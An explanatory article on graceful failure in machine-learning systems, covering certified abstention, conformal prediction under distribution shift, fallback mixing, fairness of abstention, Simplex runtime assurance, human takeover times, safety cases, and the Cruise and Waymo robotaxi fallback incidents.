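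A safe threshold can still fail the test. If the true risk is 5%, a developer needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of passing, and at most 11 of them may be wrong. To certify 50 groups at once, such as 50 types of request, the developer needs 450 cases per group, because the test must be stricter to keep the overall chance of a false certificate at 5%. If the true risk is 9%, that rises to 13,407 cases per group.

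The target also determines how often the model can answer. The table shows the coverage that Priye and colleagues could certify for four systems, using a single threshold for each. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct.

| System | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage at 80% precision | Coverage at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model calling software tools | 83% | 79% | 17% |
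| Filter for toxic comments | 89% | 100% | 97% |
| Skin lesion classifier | 86% | 100% | 52% |
| Film recommender | 76% | 65% | 32% |

Developers can merge small groups to get more data for each test, but the certificate then covers only the merged group's average. In simulations where the true error rates were known, the best way of merging raised coverage by 16 percentage points over balancing the amount of data per group. With estimated error rates, the gain was only 0.5 points. Using separate data to choose among several candidate groupings raised the gain to 6 points, but most of that came from trying varied groupings, since choosing among random ones did nearly as well.

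### What happens to a certificate under shift

All of these certificates assume that deployment data come from the same distribution as the certification data. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using CLINC150, a collection of user requests that a model sorts by intent. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the known intents. They tested five trained models, with 30 repetitions each and a precision target of 90%.

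Some scenarios raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which is label shift. Others left the inputs unchanged but turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors, which is concept shift.

| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with the exact proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
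| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% concept shift | Recertify with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% concept shift | Recertify with new labels | No threshold passed | 0% |

With the old threshold, about one answer in four was wrong, although the certificate allowed only one in ten. Reweighting the certification data to match the new mixture restored the precision, but the model then declined more than half of all requests. The mixture's exact proportions are rarely known in practice, and with estimates the model answered more requests but missed its precision target.

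Reweighting can't help with the concept shift because the inputs haven't changed, so every weight is 1 and the threshold stays the same. New labels worked at 5% severity but reduced coverage by about half. At 10%, no threshold passed in any repetition, so the system declined everything, which is safe but leaves its users without a service.

New labels help only once someone knows they are needed. Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points, but within 2,000 probes it detected only 11.3% of concept shifts of 2.5% severity. Small changes are hard to detect in small samples. Among 100 labelled answers, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% adds 2.5 errors on average, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 2.

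### Returning a set of answers

A model can also return several possible answers instead of one or none. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, produces sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability. Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the true answer. Here is the method for 80% coverage, with nine examples to keep the numbers small.

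1. Take nine labelled pictures that the model did not train on.
2. Score each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. Multiply the number of pictures plus one by the desired coverage and round up. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60.
4. For a new picture, include every label with a score of 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 40%.

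A model can output the set of all labels whose probability is above a cutoff, such as 40%. If it assigns 93% to "cat", the set contains only "cat". If it assigns 50% to "cat", 42% to "dog" and 8% to "fox", the set contains "cat" and "dog", and a person can choose between them. If the three probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%, the set is empty, which a developer can treat as an abstention.

The method relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the ten pictures (nine old and one new) is equally likely. The new picture's score for its true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, ignoring ties. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces larger sets.

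The 80% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new pictures. The coverage from a particular sample has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points with nine calibration pictures, and about 1.3 points with 999. The 80% is also an average over kinds of input. If a fifth of the pictures are taken at night, the sets could cover 85% of the day pictures and 60% of the night ones. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) notes that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution. But a developer can calibrate separately for named groups if each has enough examples.

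If every new picture is taken at night, coverage in this example falls to 60%. A new picture is no longer exchangeable with the old ones, because its score is more likely to be high.

### Conformal prediction when conditions change

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method by giving each calibration score the importance weight of its input. The new input's true score is unknown, so it is treated as infinite and given that input's weight. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights, added from the lowest score upward, reach 80% of the total.

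Suppose the three highest scores above came from night pictures, and the share of night pictures rises from one third to two thirds. Each night picture then has a weight of 2 and each day picture a weight of 0.5. For a new night picture, the total weight is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11, and 80% of that is 8.8. The accumulated weight is 7 at a score of 0.60 and 9 at 0.85, so the threshold rises to 0.85 and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the new picture's own weight were more than a fifth of the total, the threshold would be infinite and the set would contain every label. The model would then in effect be abstaining, because too few calibration examples resemble the input.

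This restores the original average guarantee, but only under pure covariate shift, when the weights are correct and the calibration data could have contained every kind of input seen in deployment. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of cases without shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised coverage under shift to 90.8%, though coverage varied more between trials because the weights reduced the effective sample size. Outside an experiment, the weights are estimates, and according to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), they must be close to the true weights for the coverage to be correct. A version for label shift also exists.

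Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumptions about the data altogether. Their method is for streams in which the true answer arrives after each prediction. It adjusts the error level α_t that it uses to form the next set:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises α_t by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine hits, so the miss rate settles at one in ten. If α_t falls below zero, the next set includes every possible answer, so it can't miss.

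Since α_t can never go far below 0 or above 1, the share of misses over T predictions must approach α as T grows. With these settings and a start at α_1 = 0.1, the gap between that share and α is at most 181/T. This bound holds under any shift, including concept shift, but it is loose until T is large. It is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and falls to 1 percentage point after 18,100.

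The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. A method could satisfy it by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. With a larger γ, the sets adjust to shift faster but vary more in size. Gibbs and Candès also gave a result for shorter periods, but their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), acknowledges that the earlier result's assumptions are unrealistic and replaces it with one that adapts to the size of the shift.

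In practice the method did better than the worst-case bound suggests. Gibbs and Candès predicted daily stock volatility with 90% intervals and measured coverage over two-year windows. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed α often missed the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed near 90%. They showed four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. Stock prices are a favourable case because the true value is known the next day, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid.

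### Falling back on a simpler prediction

Some systems have to output a prediction however strange the input is. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, mix the model's predicted distribution p_f with a fallback distribution p₀ that the developer chooses:

p(y|x) = T(x) p_f(y|x) + (1 − T(x)) p₀(y|x), with T(x) = 1/(1 + exp(g(D(x))))

D(x) measures how far an input x is from the training data, by default using a version of the Mahalanobis distance. The function g is a small neural network with only positive weights and units whose outputs never decrease as their inputs rise, so a greater distance can never lower g or raise the trust T. The units' outputs are also unbounded, so T goes to zero as the distance grows. Both properties hold whatever values training gives the parameters.

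Suppose a model predicts 35°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the fallback is a long-run average of 15°C with a standard deviation of 8°C. At T = 0.5, the combined forecast has a mean of 25°C and a standard deviation of about 11.6°C. It is more uncertain than either forecast because the two disagree. For classification, Ziomek and colleagues mix the logits instead of the probabilities, which gave better calibration in their tests.

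TrustMix leaves the original model unchanged and learns g from familiar validation data alone. It can do this because some familiar examples are further from the average than others. Removing the most distant ones from the validation data usually hurt performance under shift much more than removing the same number at random.

The table shows the median loss under shift, where loss is −ln of the probability density given to the true value. Lower is better, and a loss lower by 1 means a density about 2.7 times as high. The middle column gives results for a method that uses the same distance only to widen the model's uncertainty.

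| Shifted task | Original model | Wider uncertainty | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated function, usual size everywhere | 18.99 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| Simulated function that shrinks further out | 11.29 | 1.72 | 0.71 |
| Distorted photographs of faces | 8.36 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Weather at new stations and times | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.24 |
| Ship engine power in unusual conditions | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
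| Yelp reviews, after training on Amazon reviews | 1.72 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

TrustMix's gains are large where the original model extrapolated wildly and small on reviews. Lower loss did not always come with better calibrated intervals. On the shifted weather data, TrustMix's 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time, compared with 89% for the original model.

The default fallback is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the model's predictions on its training data. In the two simulations, a fallback that used the true distribution lowered the loss only slightly further, to 1.41 and 0.66. But both simulated functions had an average of zero everywhere, so the default was already close to right. The default would be a bad choice for hurricanes, where forecasters need to avoid predictions that are pulled towards the average storm. TrustMix requires the developer to state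 an assumption about unfamiliar conditions, but doesn't provide a way to check it.

The distance D(x) has to indicate when the model is likely to be wrong. Its rank correlation with the model's loss was positive on every task, but ranged from 0.08 for ship engines to 0.49 for faces. On heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs, replacing D(x) with an energy score raised ResNet-152's calibration error from 6.9 to 10.3 percentage points, but barely affected a Vision Transformer. The unadjusted ResNet-152 had an error of only 4.0 points, so the paper's claim that TrustMix was best or tied for best in every such test is too strong. ResNet-152 may have started out underconfident, like the newer models that Hekler and colleagues studied. Like other scores based on the input alone, D(x) misses pure concept shift.

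### Who pays when a model abstains

In Chow's rule, c is the harm of abstaining relative to the harm of a wrong answer. The developer chooses c, but often someone else bears the harm. In the Thai eye clinics, a rejected photograph could mean a long journey and a lost day's wages for the patient. If that is 0.3 times as bad for the patient as a wrong result, the model should answer only when it is at least 70% confident. A developer who considers only the specialist's time might set a quite different threshold.

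Abstention can also benefit some groups much more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested it on five datasets with known shortcuts. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases, but on the celebrity portraits, accuracy for the worst-served group fell because the shortcut made the models most confident when they were wrong about that group. On a language task, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Abstention helped every group when the researchers first used group DRO to make accuracy more equal, but group DRO requires group labels during training.

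Income prediction shows a similar problem. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), a model that abstained when uncertain had false-negative rates that differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with the largest gap between white men and black women. A version that also rejected predictions at high risk of being unfair reduced the largest gap to 20 points but performed slightly worse overall. By contrast, *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found that models predicting pupils' answers abstained at similar rates (19–22%) for every gender category. They abstained more often for older pupils (22–29%) than for younger ones (15–18%), probably because the older pupils' mathematics questions were harder.

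Whole categories of request can also go unanswered. When Priye and colleagues kept 18 types of request separate in another dataset, on average fewer than six types had any certified answers.

Prediction sets raise the same issue when people use them to make decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that the sets made people more accurate overall but could reduce accuracy on groups for which the model was poor. Cresswell and colleagues then ran trials with 600 people on three tasks, comparing ordinary sets with sets calibrated to give every group the same coverage. The equal-coverage sets made the benefits less equal on all three tasks. When people identified occupations from photographs, these sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for pictures of younger people and lowered them by 9% for pictures of older people, although the second figure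 was not statistically significant. Equal coverage requires larger sets for groups on which the model performs poorly, and a long list of options helps a person less. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size instead.

The law may treat a neutral confidence threshold as discriminatory. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a British lender whose model abstains on uncertain applications. Groups with sparse credit records would go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer. The paper argues that this could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 unless the lender can show that abstaining is a proportionate way to reduce errors. It considers it legally safer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but doesn't assume that this leads to better decisions. In the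 evidence it cites, most decisions by lenders to override a model were either no better than chance or favoured groups that were already advantaged.

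## What does it mean for a whole system to fail gracefully?

When a model declines to answer, the rest of the system still has to act. A car whose vision model can't identify an object is still moving, and a person or another program has to steer it. Whether the failure is graceful depends on the brakes, the backup software and the staff on call as well as on the model.

Engineers had terms for this long before machine learning.

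| Term | What happens after a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system goes to a state that protects people, even if service ends | A lift whose brakes clamp when the power fails |
| Fail-silent | The faulty part stops sending output instead of sending wrong output | A sensor that switches itself off after failing a self-test |
| Fail-operational | The essential task continues | An aircraft that the crew can still steer after a flight computer fails |
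| Fault-tolerant | The system contains the fault, and users notice no loss of service | A hospital whose generator supplies full power in a blackout |
| Graceful degradation | Service continues at a lower level | A building that runs dimmer lights and slower lifts on backup power |

The terms overlap. Most cars have two separate brake circuits, so a leak in one leaves about half the braking force, which is both fail-operational and a graceful degradation. A "fail-silent" part stops producing output when it fails, and the rest of the system can detect this, so it is almost the opposite of a silent failure.

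### Comparing losses instead of error rates

Suppose system A errs on 1% of cases, nobody notices any of the errors, and each costs 100 units. Its average loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 per case. System B errs on 3% of cases but catches 95% of its errors at a cost of 2 each, while the rest cost 100. Its average loss is

0.03 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100) ≈ 0.21

B makes three times as many errors as A, but its total loss is about a fifth as large because errors with a loss of 100 fall from 10 per 1,000 cases in A to 1.5 in B.

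B does better than A as long as it catches more than about 68% of its errors. False alarms add to the loss, but if each adds 2, B could raise them on about 40% of its correct answers before losing its advantage. A drop in the catch rate is the main risk, because detectors often get worse under distribution shift. If the catch rate fell to 50% while the error rate stayed the same, B's average loss would be 1.53 per case.

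### Why backup copies repeat a model's errors

Classical fault tolerance deals with parts that break. A broken part usually gives some sign, such as a missing signal or an impossible reading, and the system switches to a spare or uses the majority result from several copies. If three computers are each independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

When a neural network misreads an unfamiliar image, every calculation has run correctly and the output is an ordinary label, so there is no fault to report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, defines "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, separately from "operational safety", which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as missed detections and fog.

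Voting among three identical copies of a model achieves nothing, because all three give the same answer. Voting among three different models helps only when they err on different inputs. Suppose 0.5% of inputs mislead all three, and each model also errs independently on another 0.5%. Each model alone is then wrong on about 1% of inputs, and the majority is wrong on about 0.51%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected from independent failures that voting achieves. In this example, it would be about one half.

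Software engineers found the same problem in programs written by people. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few categories of fault accounted for most of the shared failures. Later work found that voting could still improve reliability in practice, though by less than it would with independent failures.

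For learned components, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different algorithms or kinds of sensors. For example, radar can back up a camera that fails in the dark, because darkness has little effect on radar.

### From operating conditions to safe states

Designing a system to fail gracefully starts with its operating conditions, which in driving are called the "operational design domain". Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets these conditions and the vehicle must detect when it is about to leave them. These conditions include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, road markings and type of road.

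A car can often check such conditions with a clock, a map or a rain sensor, which is easier than detecting whether an image is unlike the network's training data. But unfamiliar inputs, such as the construction worker with the loose stop sign, also occur within the stated conditions.

The next step is to list what could go wrong. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a driverless car to make an emergency stop, including broken sensors, lost radio contact, flash ice and misbehaving passengers. One entry is for situations "beyond imagination", so the list can't be complete. A fallback should therefore not depend on identifying exactly what went wrong.

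Designers then choose a safe state for each hazard. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might stop at once, because it can no longer detect what is ahead.

### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to use a complex program safely without proving that it is correct. Crenshaw (2008) characterises this approach, the Simplex architecture, as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. For example, a fast new program sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the test fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list instead, so the final answer is right however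 bad the new program is.

A car can't undo a collision, so its monitor has to intervene before anything goes wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how to do this with runtime assurance, the general name for systems that override unsafe commands during operation. These systems must distinguish states that break no rule yet from states in which the backup can still prevent a violation. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but its backup can no longer prevent the collision.

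For a car approaching an obstacle, the backup can simply brake. At speed v and deceleration a, the car takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it needs a distance of v²/(2a). If d is the distance to the obstacle, the state is safe when

v²/(2a) ≤ d

The monitor also needs a margin, because it checks only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common method of shrinking the safe region by the greatest distance the state could move before the next check.

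A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the main controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the backup must take over while the obstacle is at least 27.8 metres away. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², that distance is 105 metres. A monitor set for dry roads would switch 77 metres too late, so distribution shift can cause the fallback to fail as well as the model.

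If the assumptions about braking and sensing hold, the guarantee applies whatever the main controller does, so developers can replace or retrain a neural network without verifying the backup again. But if the car's sensors miss a pedestrian, the monitor has the wrong value for d and the guarantee no longer applies.

Switching too early is also a problem. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some ways of computing the safe region that need little computation leave out many states from which the backup could recover, so the system intervenes when it doesn't need to. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of requiring proof in advance that the backup is safe. In its case study, neural networks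 provably avoided collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

In May 2016, a runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS saved an F-16 and its pilot. The student pilot had passed out during a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

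Its requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. Otherwise, pilots might switch the system off, and one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make them do so. To avoid such pull-ups, the designers asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. From these flights, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

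### Limits, stages and rehearsals

Restricting what a system may do limits the harm from errors that no monitor catches. Limiting a car's speed, for example, greatly shortens its stopping distance, which grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², a car stops in about 9 metres from 30 km/h and 35 metres from 60 km/h. Designers can also restrict where a system operates and which of its actions are final. A software agent that drafts a payment for approval does less damage when it is wrong than one that sends the money.

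Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. The EU at first capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each type of driverless vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift this limit for automated valet parking, where the top speed is 30 km/h.

A stage has to be large enough to reveal the faults that matter. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips. The trips must also cover the conditions of the next stage, such as snow.

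Fallbacks run rarely, so their faults can go unnoticed for years. Developers can rehearse failures on a test track by disconnecting a camera or cutting the radio link. The valet-parking rules include a test in which someone overrides the system from outside the moving car. Including staff in a rehearsal also shows how long they take to respond.

### When there is no safe place to stop

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path as its fallback. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit. Circling uses fuel and needs working controls, so it is only a temporary fallback.

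Intensive care has a similar problem, because switching off a ventilator could kill the patient. If a model that adjusts the ventilator becomes unreliable, the machine could sound an alarm and return to fixed settings that a doctor chose earlier. This is safe only if those settings suit the patient until someone arrives.

Stopping can also cause harm on the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that blocked traffic or emergency vehicles by stopping. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre can't count as minimising risk if the vehicle makes it without analysing its surroundings.

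A fallback may also share a weakness with the main system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the backup controller runs on the same operating system and that system crashes, both controllers fail.

Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and the backup fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million hours. But if heavy rain causes most of the main system's failures and the backup fails 30% of the times it is needed in such rain, both fail about once in 33,000 hours.

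Remote staff can become a shared weakness in the same way. If 100 cars each need five minutes of help every ten hours, they create 50 minutes of work an hour, which three operators can handle easily. But if a power cut stops all 100 at once, the same three operators need nearly three hours to help them all.

### The minimal risk condition

Rules for automated driving call the safe state a "minimal risk condition". The EU regulation defines it as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². It may leave only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

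SAE International, an engineering association, also uses the term "minimal risk condition" in J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must take over when the system prompts them to, while a level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

This is circular, according to a 2022 critique from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. If the condition is whatever state the system can reach in the circumstances, any system that reliably stops would qualify as level 4. The critique proposes separating the condition a system can reach from the one we should expect of it.

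If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be the best that any driver could do, including the automated system. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may still be the best that the system can do, but the system has failed because the car itself could still reach the shoulder. Judging the system by what the car can still do holds developers responsible for leaving out backup sensors, although the line between the driving system and the rest of the car isn't always clear.

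New UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance in which acceptable end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted in April 2026 that companies would not have to report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place. A fleet's record of reaching the condition would therefore not show whether its vehicles had stopped somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing.

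Kröger and Brettin found that existing rules and standards contain little about what should happen after the stop. A remote operator may have to understand the scene from camera images, check whether the fault has gone and decide whether to move the car. Under the 2022 EU rules, the operator may not drive the car remotely but can ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, particularly when an operator suddenly has to help several vehicles after hours with nothing to do.

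### Handing control to a person

Many systems rely on a person as the fallback, but the time people need to take over varies widely. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 65 metres in 2 seconds and almost 870 metres in 26.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task other than driving. Age had no consistent effect.

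A review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, reports that alerts shortened takeover time by 64.7% and head-up displays by 14.8%. But a car can give an alert only if it detects the problem, so after a silent failure the driver has to notice the danger unaided.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give drivers. In the 129 studies, takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 0.3% of drivers would need more than ten seconds. If distraction doubled both the average and the standard deviation, about 9% would.

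In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) made the related point that collisions come from the slowest takeovers. They also noted that the combined studies measured how long people took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards. A driver may grab the wheel within two seconds but need longer to understand the traffic. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* therefore studies how long drivers take to regain stable control.

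People are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice its usual distance. They missed about one in six of these jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second.

Better automation can make this worse. According to the driver-assistance rules on EUR-Lex, drivers tend to trust a better system more and supervise it less. A better system also gives them less practice at taking over. If a car needs the driver to take over once in 10,000 hours, an owner who drives 400 hours a year will have to do so about once in 25 years.

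A driver can be a reasonable fallback when the car gives a clear warning well in advance, as it might before leaving a motorway. A driver who has had nothing to do for months is a much weaker defence against sudden, undetected errors.

### Safety cases

A developer still has to convince others that all these parts work together. One way is a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. For example, the claim "the car is safe when fog appears" might rest on three smaller claims, each needing its own evidence: the car detects fog early enough, it can stop within the distance it can still see, and other drivers have time to react.

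The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) recommended that the British government use safety cases for low-speed automated vehicles. It advised against detailed technical rules because the technology was changing fast and there was no standard way to show that such vehicles were safe.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved two global regulations for automated driving that follow a similar approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on tests with fixed pass marks. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that one of the two would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties objected within six months.

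Critics argue that a safety case can reassure people without proving anything. Leveson, who worked on the 1986 experiment, has argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thinks they would learn more by trying to show that it is unsafe.

In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

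The evidence in a learned system's safety case may come from conditions that differ from deployment. For example, a test with a fog machine on a closed track in daylight only weakly supports a claim about natural fog at night. The safety case can look complete even though its most important evidence comes from a different distribution.

Tests with fixed pass marks have the same problem, because they also cover only the conditions someone chose. A safety case at least lets its authors record assumptions that later data can contradict, such as "the car detects fog before visibility falls below 100 metres". Without such statements, nothing that happens on the road can show that the safety case was wrong.

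## What have robotaxi incidents shown about fallback behaviour?

Robotaxis carry no driver who could take over, so their fallbacks have to work in ordinary traffic. Recall reports and public hearings in the United States describe several occasions when they did not. The best-documented cases involve Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service.

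### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

The car had detected a collision, but according to Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, the software classified it as a side impact. Leaving the traffic lane is usually sensible after a minor side impact, and Cruise had designed the pullover to reach a minimal risk condition. One camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not track them as part of a person. The fallback depended on the software classifying the crash correctly, and it had no separate check that the space under the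 car was clear.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after such a crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver by then, so road testing alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

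California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise's first reports to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waiting for an answer in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, by contrast, Waymo's cars stood still when they should have moved, after a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco.

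Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power outage. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

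A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the staff can clear 40 requests a minute but receive 100. The backlog grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help at that point will wait 15 minutes for an answer. If new requests then fall to 20 a minute, the staff still need half an hour to clear the backlog.

With half as many cars and the same staff, there would be 50 requests a minute. After ten minutes, only 100 would be waiting, and the delay would be two and a half minutes. Doubling the fleet therefore makes the delay six times as long. A procedure that works in a real outage can be too slow a year later because the fleet has grown, even if each car behaves exactly as before.

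Two months after the blackout, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). City politicians objected that some of these staff were in the Philippines. The distance probably mattered little, because the median one-way connection delay to staff abroad was about a quarter of a second, while cars were waiting for minutes.

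Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times, according to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Many accounts misreport this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. A company spokesperson said that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so each car stopped about twice on average. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes the stops as lasting two minutes or more. There was about one such stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although the counts of stops and crossings may not cover exactly the same hours.

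At least three of the cars hindered emergency services, according to a summary of a March 2026 hearing by the county's transport authority, SFCTA. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on two calls, including the substation fire. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

The cars had detected their own uncertainty and asked for help, as designed. City staff noticed the stalled cars almost at once, but the surge in requests that delayed help for the cars also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which the city used to report blocked streets. The city's dispatch centre called the hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

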